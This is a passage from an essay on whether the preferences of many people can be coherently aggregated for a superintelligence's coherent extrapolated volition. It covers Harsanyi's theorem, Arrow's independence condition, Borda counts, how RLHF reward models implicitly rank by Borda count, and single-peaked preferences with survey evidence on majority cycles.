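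Mennen showed that an AI that favors equality more than this can leave everyone with lower expected utility. Suppose option A is worth 0 to the first of two people and 4 to the second, B is worth 1 to each, and C is worth 4 to the first and 0 to the second. The AI will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with equal probability. An AI that always protects the worst-off person picks B in both cases, so each person expects 1. An AI that adds utilities picks A in the first case and C in the second, so each person expects 2. Before they know which choice will come up, both people would prefer the AI that adds utilities.

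An egalitarian can reply that they agree only because neither knows who will lose. Under the sum, one of them is certain to end up with nothing. Some philosophers therefore accept the unanimity condition for outcomes but reject it for gambles, which blocks Harsanyi's proof at its first step. I think this position is defensible, but it means CEV would sometimes override what everybody wants. Relaxing the condition only slightly would change little. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when violations of unanimity are small, the group's utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

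### Paperclips, staples and a coin

Wei Dai attacked the first assumption instead. Suppose one agent gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, while another wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A fair coin toss between paperclips and staples would give each an expected utility of 0.5, which is better for both than fighting. But each would rather fight than accept the other's choice for certain, which would give it 0.

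A machine that maximizes a weighted sum can't strictly prefer the coin toss. If the agents' weights are *w* and *v*, paperclips are worth *w*, staples *v*, and the coin toss (*w* + *v*)/2, which is never more than the larger of the two. With equal weights the machine is indifferent, and if paperclips were even slightly easier to make, it would pursue only them. Wei Dai made this point about a similar case in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a 2008 message to the SL4 list.

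Ann, Ben and Cal face a milder version. Each of the three futures gives somebody a utility of 0, while an equal lottery over them gives Ann an expected 0.53, Ben 0.63 and Cal 0.4. No set of weights makes this lottery better than all three futures, because its weighted total is the average of theirs. Another commenter gave the example of rolling a die to decide which of six people gets the only slice of pie. The roll seems fair, but an agent that maximizes expected utility can't prefer it to every one of its possible results.

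Mennen didn't accept the requirement that the AI leave nobody worse off, because he didn't want its behavior to depend so heavily on the status quo. Another commenter pointed out that the requirement would protect a kidnapper who enjoyed keeping a slave. Wei Dai answered that anyone who expected to lose would have a reason to shut the project down, and that fairness could produce the same conflict even without the requirement.

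A commenter credited Yudkowsky with a more direct reply, which is to let the AI's utility function depend on a coin toss. The agents toss the coin first, then build a machine whose utility function counts only paperclips or only staples. Each agent's expected utility is 0.5, and the finished machine maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way. The toss has to come before the machine is built, because a machine whose utility function ranked tossing a coin above making either product would have a reason to toss again as soon as the coin landed. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the programmers could roll a die to choose a row of the table of weights.

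Wei Dai agreed that this works technically but found it unsatisfying. The agents have to work out for themselves which lottery is fair, and the AI then carries out the result without representing what they jointly wanted. The reply preserves the assumption that the AI maximizes expected utility, but somebody still has to choose the odds, which is no easier than choosing the weights.

### When people believe different things

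Harsanyi's theorem takes the probabilities as given. Suppose a project will lead either to A or to B. Ann is 90% sure of A, so she expects a utility of 0.96. Ben is 90% sure of B, so he expects 0.9. Both prefer the project to a fair coin toss between A and B, which would give Ann an expected utility of 0.8 and Ben 0.5. But if the AI thinks the project is equally likely to lead to A or B, it will rate the project and the coin toss equally. If the coin toss came with a tiny bonus, the AI would choose it, even though Ann and Ben would both still prefer the project.

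Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, because the two people agree only as a result of conflicting beliefs. Mongin proved in the 1990s that when people differ in beliefs as well as tastes, a group can't in general both respect unanimous preferences and maximize expected utility, even for a single profile of preferences. Peitler and Schlag (2024) summarize his results in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*.

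Wei Dai raised this literature in the discussion of Mennen's post. Mennen answered that the AI would have better probability estimates than anyone else, so the unanimity condition could refer to what people would want if they shared its estimates. This fits CEV well, since CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more. In the example, Ann and Ben would both see the project as a coin toss, and their agreement would disappear.

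But people who start from different *priors*, the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence, can see the same evidence and still disagree. Wei Dai wasn't sure that humans have a common prior. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines two conditions together: the group follows every unanimous preference, and it never ranks one option at least as high as another when nobody does. Under these conditions, the group can respect everyone's preferences only if they all share a single prior. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who are too unsure to settle on one set of probabilities. It finds that their tastes still combine as a weighted sum, but that respecting unanimity is harder than earlier results suggested. A defender of CEV can use Mennen's answer only by assuming that extrapolation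 makes people's beliefs, including their priors, converge.

### Goetz's argument against averaging

Phil Goetz, another LessWrong writer, argued in 2010 that averaging value systems would damage them. He modeled a value system as a network in which each value has a strength from 0 to 1 and each pair of values has a correlation from −1 to 1, which is positive if the two usually support the same actions. To measure *internal conflict*, he multiplied the two strengths and the correlation together for each pair, added up the results and reversed the sign.

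Averaging everyone's strengths produces a system with exactly as much conflict as you would get, on average, by taking each value from a randomly chosen person. Goetz assumed that evolution and reflection had made real people's values fit together better than such a random mixture. If so, the averaged system has more conflict than a typical person.

His worked example has three values. The middle one agrees perfectly with the other two, which oppose each other. One person holds the middle value and the first of the others at full strength, and another person holds the middle value and the second at full strength. Each person's values have a conflict of −1. Averaging them gives the middle value a strength of 1 and the other two ½ each, with a conflict of −0.75. Raising either ½ to 1 lowers the conflict to −1, so the average is unstable, because anyone who had these values and wanted less conflict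 would change them.

The mathematics is correct, but commenters questioned whether conflict of this kind is bad. One commenter prefers large loaves of bread to small ones and cheap loaves to expensive ones. These preferences usually conflict, but the sensible response is to trade size against price rather than stop caring about either, and a utility function does this. A weighted sum of consistent utility functions is itself a consistent utility function, so it can't contain the kind of contradiction Goetz feared. His argument about stability is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that an averaged set of values might not survive further reflection. That instability would matter if the programmers gave the averaged values to a system that kept revising its goals.

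### Who gets how much weight

Harsanyi's theorem gives a defender of CEV a good answer to the claim that different people's preferences can't form a coherent whole. If extrapolated people maximize expected utility and have the same beliefs, a weighted sum of their utilities is coherent and never goes against a preference they all share. The defender still has to choose the weights, and most of the hard moral questions are about that choice.

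Mennen's remedy for the utility monsters that Yuan warned about is to multiply their utilities by a small number. If Ann's numbers are ten times too large, a weight of one tenth corrects them. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky, builds an approach to ethics on Harsanyi's theorem. In a comment on the post, Nebel argued that the case for one being outweighing everyone else needs assumptions that Harsanyi didn't make, such as utilities without an upper limit. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1 and the weights are equal, Ann can at most cancel out one other person. So the theorem doesn't require letting a utility monster outweigh everyone else, but it also doesn't provide a way to tell a person who really does feel things more intensely than others from someone with inflated numbers.

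Yudkowsky called the choice of scaling factor "the big issue". He would reject a trade that gave a paperclip maximizer a whole star's worth of paperclips for every small happy creature he gained, even if the trade left him better off. He suggested that a fair scale might depend on the amount of matter each side affects. Mennen replied that giving the paperclip maximizer a tiny weight, or none, would produce the result Yudkowsky wanted. That works for this case, but Yudkowsky was asking for a general principle. A weight of zero would also make the machine ignore the maximizer when it could help it without making anyone else worse off.

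Equal weights can be unfair even when everyone's utility is scaled correctly. Mennen imagined an egoist, who cares only about his own happiness, and an altruist, who cares about the average of his own happiness and the egoist's. If their utilities are added with equal weights, the egoist's happiness gets a weight of 1.5 and the altruist's gets 0.5. Their happiness counts equally only if the egoist's preferences are ignored and the altruist's alone are followed. CEV would constantly face this problem, because people who were more like who they wish they were would presumably care more about one another.

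The programmers must also decide who gets any weight. Mennen first suggested including everyone alive when a superintelligence appears. Commenters pointed out that this would reward people for having children who shared their values, or for killing people who didn't. One gave the example of the United States attacking Russia with nuclear weapons just beforehand. Choosing an earlier cutoff date would reduce the incentive, though any date would be somewhat arbitrary.

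Another approach is to derive the weights from an agreement. *A fungibility theorem*, a companion to Mennen's post, uses a geometrical argument that doesn't assume the group maximizes expected utility. Each available policy is a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities it gives each person. Random mixtures of policies fill in the space between these points, so together they form a convex shape. At any point on its edge where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, a flat surface touches the shape, and the slope of that surface gives a set of weights. Any efficient compromise therefore maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. Wei Dai objected that people would first have to bargain their way to a compromise and then derive the weights from it, so the machine would only repeat a decision they had already made. If the available futures changed, the same method of bargaining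 could produce different weights.

Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's theorem and add conditions until only one set of weights is left. Their rules scale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then add them with equal weight. If the three futures are the only options, this gives the first row of the table of weights, so the machine would bring about C. To arrive at these weights, Peitler and Schlag had to weaken either independence or the assumption that removing an option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.

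## Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives

Peitler and Schlag's rule chooses C for Ann, Ben and Cal when A, B and C are the only futures to choose from. Adding a fourth future that none of them wants can make the rule choose A instead. The rule therefore violates independence, as do most procedures that escape Arrow's theorem. How much this matters depends on what independence forbids, and the people who argued about CEV used the word for two different conditions.

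### Two conditions with one name

Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and varies the preferences, while the condition in Muehlhauser's post (written as lukeprog) keeps the preferences fixed and adds an option. Schlag (2023) lists two similar restrictions separately, one that stops the group's preferences from depending on the menu of options and one that stops them from depending on what people think of options outside it.

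Arrow's condition neither implies nor follows from the requirement that a new option leave the order of the old ones unchanged. Suppose the machine ranks every conceivable future by Borda count and uses that ranking to order whichever futures are available. A new option can't change the order of the old ones, because it was already in the ranking. But people's opinions of C can still affect how A ranks against B, which violates Arrow's condition. Now suppose a different machine follows the majority when there are two futures and copies Ann's ranking when there are more. It meets Arrow's condition on any fixed set of futures, but adding C can reverse the order of A and B.

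Arrow's theorem requires his own version of independence, because its proof compares profiles over a fixed set of options. Muehlhauser's four criteria contradict one another only if independence has that meaning. Taken literally, they are compatible even for a machine that must accept every profile, because the Borda count on a master list meets all four.

The two are easy to confuse because we can translate one situation into the other. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) uses a fixed set of candidates and treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last.

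### Two rules that break it

Suppose three people rank the futures A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The two then change their ranking to B, A, C. The table shows the Borda points before and after.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| After the change | 8 | 7 | 0 |

B leads before the change and A leads after it, though nobody has changed their view of A against B. All five people rank C below B in both profiles, so C was never a serious competitor, yet its place in the rankings determined whether A or B came first.

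The other rule is Peitler and Schlag's normalized sum, which adds utilities on 0-to-1 scales and gives A 1.2, B 1.6 and C 1.9. If we add a future D that is worth 0 to Ann and Cal and −9 to Ben, Ann's and Cal's scales stay the same, but Ben's has to stretch to include D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, old scale | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −9 |
| Ben, new scale | 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
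| Cal | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, using Ben's new scale | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.99 | 0 |

A now beats C because of D, an option that all three people like less than A. Ben's preference for C over A counted for 0.9 on the old scale, enough to outweigh Ann's side, but it counts for only 0.09 on the new one. The reversal happens whenever D is worth less than −3.5 to Ben.

This example breaks Muehlhauser's condition if D is a new option. If D was always on the list and only Ben's opinion of it has changed, the example breaks Arrow's condition, and also Sen's weaker version for cardinal utilities, since everyone's original utilities for A and C haven't changed.

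ThrustVectoring, a commenter on the 2013 post, proposed adding everyone's rescaled utilities, removing the option with the lowest total, rescaling over the remaining options, and repeating. In the first round, with all four futures, A leads and D drops out. In the second, C leads and A drops out. In the last, Ann and Ben both prefer B to C, so B wins. A, B and C each lead in one round, although nobody's preferences change.

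### Reasons for and against independence

In 1963 Arrow defended his condition on the grounds that we can observe people's preferences among the options a society can actually choose, but not among impossible ones. This is a weak reason in the case of CEV, because the machine works from models of people's minds and could use them to estimate preferences about any future. It is not very convincing for elections either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Gerry Mackie's example of the American election of 2000. It seems right that the ranking of Bush against Gore should not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, but Arrow's condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The encyclopedia calls it surprising how little anyone has said in defense of the condition.

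A better reason to require independence is to prevent spoilers. In an example that Maskin bases on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins if the rule is to elect the candidate with the most first places, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio splits the opposing vote. If Rubio's supporters ranked Kasich first, any sensible rule would put Kasich ahead of Trump, so a sensible rule that satisfies independence must also put Kasich ahead in the original example.

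In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky supported his doubts about the condition with the example of an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend, so that nobody can become a utility monster. He thought it might be right to let people pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about. Removing an option that would have lost anyway could then change what somebody has to pay to block a different one.

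Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 credits each, and Ann prefers A to C while Ben prefers C to A. Some other people want D, and blocking it takes 70 credits. Ben finds D intolerable, so he spends 70 credits to block it and has only 30 left to spend against A. Ann outbids him with 40. If D had never been possible, Ben could have spent all 100 credits against A and outbid Ann's 40. The possibility of D therefore changes the choice between A and C, even though D is not chosen, and Yudkowsky thinks this can be morally correct.

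The example makes independence look optional, but it doesn't show that Ben should lose. The auction rewards anyone who can put a frightening option on the list, since Ben has to use up his credits to stop it. Normalized sums prevent Ann from becoming a utility monster, but they similarly leave Ben with less say about everything else because he has a greater horror of one future.

A stronger argument against independence, which the encyclopedia attributes to Marc Fleurbaey, is based on fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Ben has three apples and eleven oranges. An allocation is *envy-free* if neither would rather have the other's basket. If we propose taking one apple and one orange from Ben and giving them to Ann, she will be in favor and he will be against, whatever their tastes in fruit. But whether the allocation is envy-free before or after the transfer depends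 on their tastes, and specifically on how they would feel about swapping baskets. Swapping baskets is not one of the options being compared, so independence forbids the group's ranking from taking those preferences into account. If extrapolated people cared about this kind of fairness, a machine that obeyed independence could not act on it.

Many economists have given up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the 2013 post notes. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) blames logical positivism, the philosophical movement that tied meaning to observation, for leading Arrow to impose the condition on ethical judgments.

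In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive the normalized sum from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences among gambles, and prove that no other rule meets their requirements. Their main change is to drop the part of independence that makes the group's preferences insensitive to how strongly people feel. Their abstract quotes an argument for this. If comparisons between people have to come from each person's own preferences, then evidence that Ann prefers A to B more strongly than Ben prefers B to A must come partly from how they rank A and B against other options, and a rule that depends only on how people rank A against B can't use that evidence.

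Maskin also wants strength of preference to count, but he uses only rankings. Suppose an observer knows how Ben ranks three futures and nothing else about them. If C is between B and A in his ranking, the gap between B and A runs from his best future to his worst, but if C is above or below both, the gap covers only part of that distance. So on average Ben's preference for B over A is stronger when C is in between. Maskin's weaker condition therefore requires two profiles to give the same group ranking of A and B only if each person ranks A against B the same way in both profiles and puts the same number of options between them. The two people in the Borda example moved C from between B and A to below both, so the weaker condition allows the result to change.

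Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition together with several milder ones. The rule must accept every profile of preferences, treat people alike and treat options alike. It must respond when an option gains support, and its result must not change abruptly when preferences change slightly. If separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, the top option must also come first when the groups combine. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines other rules that Maskin's weaker condition allows. Maskin's proof needs a continuum of voters, and humanity is finite, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in preferences should not matter too much.

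The theorem is a good answer to anyone who says that no reasonable rule exists for rankings, but I'm less convinced that it gives CEV the right rule. Ben ranks the options B, C, A, so a Borda count treats the steps from B to C and from C to A as equal, although his utility falls by 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. Maskin ignores such numbers because he knows of no experiment that could check them except through choices between gambles, because attitudes to risk are not the same as strength of preference, and because voters would have an incentive to exaggerate. Exaggeration is less of a problem for a machine with an accurate model of Ben, but Maskin's point about risk still applies.

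The Borda count also involves comparisons between people. As Maskin notes, one person who ranks A two places above B cancels two people who rank B one place above A. This exchange rate follows from his conditions taken together, though it isn't explicit in any of them.

### Borda counts in reward models

AI developers already use something close to a Borda count, perhaps without having meant to. To train a chatbot on human feedback, they usually show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A *reward model* learns to predict these judgments by giving each answer a score, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The standard method assumes that answer *y* beats answer *z* with probability

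1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

where *r* is the score. This formula makes sense if people basically agree and sometimes make mistakes. When they really disagree, training has to combine their preferences in some way.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the scores then rank the answers by Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of beating a randomly drawn answer equals the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn answer, which is its Borda score. The predicted average rises with the answer's score *r*, so answers with higher Borda scores get higher values of *r*.

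In the example with five people, 40% prefer B to A and all of them prefer B to C, so B wins an average of 70% of its comparisons. A averages 60%, because 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. The reward model would therefore score B above A, even though most people prefer A to B. After the two people move C to the bottom, A's average rises to 80% and it overtakes B.

Such a model also loses information about how strong preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who needed the information. Yudkowsky's case of the 60% and the 10% requires the opposite result.

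The match with the Borda count is exact only with unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Halpern and colleagues describe how practice departs from these conditions. Some developers first replace people's judgments on each pair with the majority's, so training ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is a different voting rule. Real reward models also calculate all their scores from one shared set of parameters, so adjusting those to fit one comparison changes the fit of others. For models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, Ge and colleagues proved that training can rank *z* above *y* even when everyone prefers *y*. That violates the Pareto condition, which the Borda count satisfies. A CEV that approximated a Borda count in the same way could violate the Pareto condition as well as independence.

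### Which futures are on the list

If CEV ranks all possible futures at once, a defender could say that D was always on the list, which would answer the complaint about new options. But somebody still has to decide what counts as one future, and with a Borda count this decision can determine the winner.

Ann, Ben and Cal's Borda count is a three-way tie. Suppose the list also contains a near-copy of B, such as the same future with one tree in a different place, and all three people rank it just below B. With four options, the points run from 3 to 0, and B wins with 6 against 5 for A and 4 for C. Adding a near-copy of A or C instead would make that future win. Possible futures differ in countless small details, so a complete list would consist almost entirely of near-copies, and the result could depend on how finely the programmers distinguish them.

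Chatbots have the same problem, since they can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues, who reduce an answer's weight as the number of similar answers grows. They prove that near-copies then have little effect on the scores. But somebody has to choose how to measure similarity. To compare futures, they would have to decide, for example, whether a world with different music is further from ours than a world with different laws.

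Normalized sums are not sensitive to copies, because they depend on each person's best and worst options, which a near-copy hardly changes. If D is worth −9 to all three people rather than only to Ben, all three scales shrink by the same factor and C wins again. The result therefore depends on how bad the worst future is for one person compared with the others, even though no one would ever choose these futures.

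Excluding futures that everyone likes less than some alternative would remove D from the example, but it wouldn't solve the general problem. If Ann liked D slightly more than A, valuing it at 1.1, D would stay on the list, and A would still beat C by 2.01 to 1.99.

Best and worst futures may not exist. Suppose Ann values each additional happy year as much as the last, and there is no limit to how many she could have. Then she has no best future to score as 1. As the machine extends her scale to include longer lives, her preferences among A, B and C count for less and less, approaching nothing. If her utilities approached a ceiling without reaching it, the machine could use the ceiling as 1. A finite number of possible futures would also solve the problem, though the machine would have to search them for each person's worst.

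The list also gets shorter as the machine acts. The machine might start with all four futures, aim for A, and take a first step that happens to make D impossible. If it then rescales everyone's utilities over the remaining futures, C scores highest and the machine switches to it, without having learned anything new about what people want. It can avoid this by keeping the original scales, but then it maximizes a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with Ben's weight reduced to a tenth because of a future that can no longer happen.

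### If only one profile is ever actual

Little's objection to Arrow, that new tastes would mean a new order, suggests a more radical way to give up independence. Humanity will have only one set of extrapolated preferences, so perhaps it doesn't matter what the machine would have done with another. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a similar position for decades. He wrote that only one of the possible profiles was needed, and it could be any of them.

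With a single profile, Arrow's independence condition has no effect, because there is no other profile to compare it with. In the 1970s several economists, among them Robert Parks, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, replaced it with *neutrality*, which requires the group to decide between A and B the same way it decides between C and D if the same people are on each side. They proved that a single profile can then be enough to produce a dictator.

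*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem: Two Simple Single-Profile Versions* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives an easy proof for two people that applies to Ann and Cal's rankings. Ann ranks A, B, C and Cal ranks C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the group does too.

1. If the group prefers A to C, Ann has won a disagreement with Cal. By neutrality she wins all their disagreements. Where they agree, the Pareto condition gives both of them what they want, so she is a dictator.
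2. If the group prefers C to A, the same argument makes Cal a dictator.
3. If the group is indifferent between A and C, then C is as good as A, and A is better than B. So C is better than B. Cal wanted that and Ann did not, so again Cal is a dictator.

Adding Ben removes the problem, at least while there are only three futures. Each pair of futures divides the three people differently, so neutrality never applies. The group could rank the futures C, B, A, which is nobody's own ranking, without violating any of the conditions. The theorem for larger groups brings the dictator back, but it requires a more varied list of options, in which every possible pattern of preferences over three options occurs in some triple.

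CEV might well meet this requirement, though it sounds demanding for a population of billions. Suppose everybody wants more of some good for themselves and doesn't care how the rest is divided. For any pattern of preferences, the machine can then describe three ways of dividing the good that produce it, giving each person a large, medium or small share in each as the pattern requires. Extrapolated people might care too much about each other for this to work, but a defender of CEV shouldn't rely on there being too few kinds of disagreement to meet the requirement.

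Neutrality is easier to reject. Samuelson imagined dividing 100 chocolates between two people who both want as many as they can get. If one person has all of them, it seems better to give one to the other. But the two people disagree about every further transfer in the same way, so neutrality requires the group to approve those too, until the second person has all 100. Feldman and Serrano reply that the group could be indifferent between all the divisions, and that majority voting satisfies neutrality, as does any procedure that counts preferences without weighing their strength. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to weigh the strength of preferences. If Ben cares a great deal whether A or B happens, and hardly at all which of two other futures happens, a machine that follows Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal must be free to follow Ben's preference in the first case and go against it in the second.

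In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) call the argument over the number of profiles a red herring. They argue that Samuelson, like Little, was really rejecting the requirement that results at different profiles match. They also find him inconsistent, because he praised Arrow's independence condition while attacking neutrality. But they agree with him that the impossibility theorems did not affect his approach.

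The same reply works for CEV, though it leaves the programmers with little guidance. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that Samuelson's own function was useless for deciding policy because he specified nothing about its form beyond the Pareto condition. If nothing connected the results at different profiles, a rule that copied Ann at one profile and Cal at another would be as acceptable as any other. Dhillon and Mertens keep part of the connection that independence provided, and so does Maskin, but the two approaches lead to different rules.

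## Checking whether extrapolated preferences would converge

A defender of CEV can also deny the objection's third premise, unrestricted domain, by arguing that extrapolation would make people's preferences more alike. Only some profiles would then be possible, and a rule for those profiles might meet all of Arrow's other conditions. If so, the machine would not have to give up independence or use any information beyond rankings.

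Muehlhauser didn't use this reply, because in the scenario he described under the username lukeprog, people's beliefs about the facts converge more than their preferences do. Two people who know exactly what a future would be like can still disagree about whether they want it. But a defender of coherent extrapolated volition doesn't need everyone to want the same thing.

### How little agreement is enough

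Suppose the only effect of reflection is that Cal comes to prefer B to A. This is a small change, since his utilities for them were just 0.2 apart. He now ranks the futures C, B, A, while Ann still ranks them A, B, C and Ben still ranks them B, C, A. Ben and Cal prefer B to A, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. The majority ranking is now B, C, A, with no cycle, although the three people still have different favorites.

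They now agree on how to arrange the futures along a line, from least to most alteration of human minds. In this example, A leaves human minds as they are, B allows modest alterations, and C allows any alteration. Ann wants as little alteration as possible, Cal wants as much as possible, and Ben is in between. Each likes a future less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Cal's original ranking of C, A, B doesn't fit this line, because he most wanted unlimited alteration but preferred none to the compromise.

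The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always gives a transitive ranking. The winner is the favorite of the median person, who has as many people's favorites on one side as on the other. When nobody is indifferent between two options, the proof is short:

1. Compare the median person's favorite with any option to its left. The median person prefers the favorite, and so does everyone whose own favorite is at the same point or further right. Together they are a majority. The same argument works for options to the right, so the median favorite beats everything else.
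2. Remove that option. People's preferences among the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of those options beats all the others.
3. Repeat until no options are left. Each option beats all those removed after it, so there is no cycle.

Arrow's proof fails here because it depends on somebody ranking the futures C, A, B, which the line rules out. Majority voting then meets all his other conditions, provided the possible profiles vary enough that no one person is always on the winning side. The programmers wouldn't need to know which line people would settle on, since majority voting works for any line.

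With an even number of people, majority voting can violate transitivity even when every ranking is single-peaked. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A, and both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. The two people tie on A against B and on B against C, so transitivity would require A to be at least as good as C, yet both prefer C. The programmers could solve this by adding what the economist Hervé Moulin called a "phantom" voter, an imaginary person with a fixed ranking that fits the line, who would affect only the closest votes.

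Amartya Sen found a weaker condition in 1966, called *value restriction*. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks last, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. We can leave out people who are indifferent among all three, but the number who remain must be odd. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the option in the middle of the line last. Of the 216 profiles of strict rankings that Ann, Ben and Cal could have over three options, 168 are single-peaked along some line and 204 are value-restricted. The 12 that are not value-restricted are exactly the ones with a majority cycle.

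The reply is therefore logically valid, because Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if extrapolation leaves only profiles of this kind. But the restriction has to cover every set of three futures. If people could still have any combination of rankings over some set of three, Arrow's theorem would apply to that set, and one person would decide among those futures.

Another problem with the reply is that majority voting ignores how strongly people want things. Suppose Cal's utilities are now 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 1 for C. Everyone's utilities then add up to 1.9 for C and 1.8 for B, but the majority ranking puts B first. Yudkowsky wrote that coherence was not simply a majority vote, so the reply defends a different rule from the one he wanted.

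### Futures that differ in more than one way

Suppose futures differ in how far people spread into space as well as in how far they alter their minds, and that we measure both on scales from 0 to 15. Each person has an ideal combination and prefers whichever future is closer to it. The table gives these distances and adds a new future, E. Coordinates list space first and minds second.

| | A (5, 14) | B (0, 4) | C (10, 4) | E (11, 0) |
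|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, ideal (4, 14) | 1.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| Ben, ideal (2, 4) | 10.4 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Cal, ideal (9, 7) | 8.1 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 |

Ann, Ben and Cal again have their original rankings of A, B and C, so the majority cycle is back, even though each of them simply wants a future close to their ideal. E makes things worse, because three majority votes can lead from C to E, which all three people like less than C. Ann and Ben prefer B to C, Ann and Cal prefer A to B, and Ben and Cal prefer E to A.

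Majority voting in two or more dimensions typically produces cycles. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) summarizes the two main results. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an option is sure to beat all the others only if people's ideal points are symmetrical around it, with each person on one side balanced by someone on the opposite side. Barbaro and Kurella consider this highly unlikely in a large electorate. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this symmetry, a cycle can extend across the entire set of options, which could give whoever controls the order of the votes great power over the result.

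Settling each question separately, as a defender might suggest, would still leave a majority wanting to change the result. The median answers are 4 for space and 7 for minds, but Ann and Cal would both rather have 5 and 8. The outcome would also depend on how the programmers divided the future into questions.

Other restrictions on preferences are often too weak to avoid Arrow's conclusion. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey the kinds of preferences that economists usually assume, such as wanting more of every good, and report that some version of Arrow's theorem typically still holds, except when preferences are single-peaked along one dimension. Many of the proofs begin with a set of three options that people could rank in any way, which gives a dictator over those three. The proofs then link this set to overlapping ones to show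 that the same person is the dictator over all of them.

Selfishness rules out most preference profiles when people are dividing a single good, such as a pie. With two or more goods, selfish people can still differ in how they trade one against another. Le Breton and Weymark cite unpublished work from 1976 in which Eric Maskin proved an impossibility result for this case, using a somewhat stronger condition than independence. A defender of CEV therefore has to show that extrapolated preferences would have a structure that avoids the impossibility, not just that extrapolated people would be reasonable or kind.

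### How often cycles occur

If people rank options at random, a defender can't count on cycles being rare. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the probability of at least one majority cycle then approaches 1 exponentially as the number of options grows. The proof divides the options into small separate sets, each with a fixed chance of containing a cycle. For example, if three people rank 300 futures, there are 100 separate sets of three, each with a 12 in 216 chance of a cycle, so the probability that at least one set contains a cycle is above 99%.

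A cycle among bad futures may not matter if one future beats all the others. More importantly, people don't form their preferences at random. Barbaro and Kurella examined surveys of 424,413 respondents from 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into rankings. Only one election, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, had a cycle that left no candidate who beat all the others, and that cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the respondents to correct for groups the survey had under-represented. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five.

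Cycles were rare because some rankings were much less common than others. In particular, few people put the party in the middle of the political spectrum last. Almost every possible ranking still occurs in large surveys, so the conditions of Black and Sen rarely hold exactly. People also didn't all see politics along a single line. Three underlying dimensions were needed to describe the ratings in 49% of the elections, and two in another 34%.

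The Dutch election of 2017 shows how this prevents cycles even when votes are close. The centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle. The only ranking that counts toward both reversals is GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents chose that ranking, so adding a few more respondents from the same population would almost never have reversed both results.

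These are strong data about elections, but CEV is different. The voters were choosing among a handful of parties that had spent years presenting themselves as left, right or center, whereas a superintelligence would have to compare a vast number of futures that nobody had placed on such a scale. The voters' preferences also hadn't been extrapolated. The surveys show that ordinary disagreement seldom produces cycles, but not whether knowing more and thinking longer would make cycles rarer or more common.

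### What discussion does to preferences

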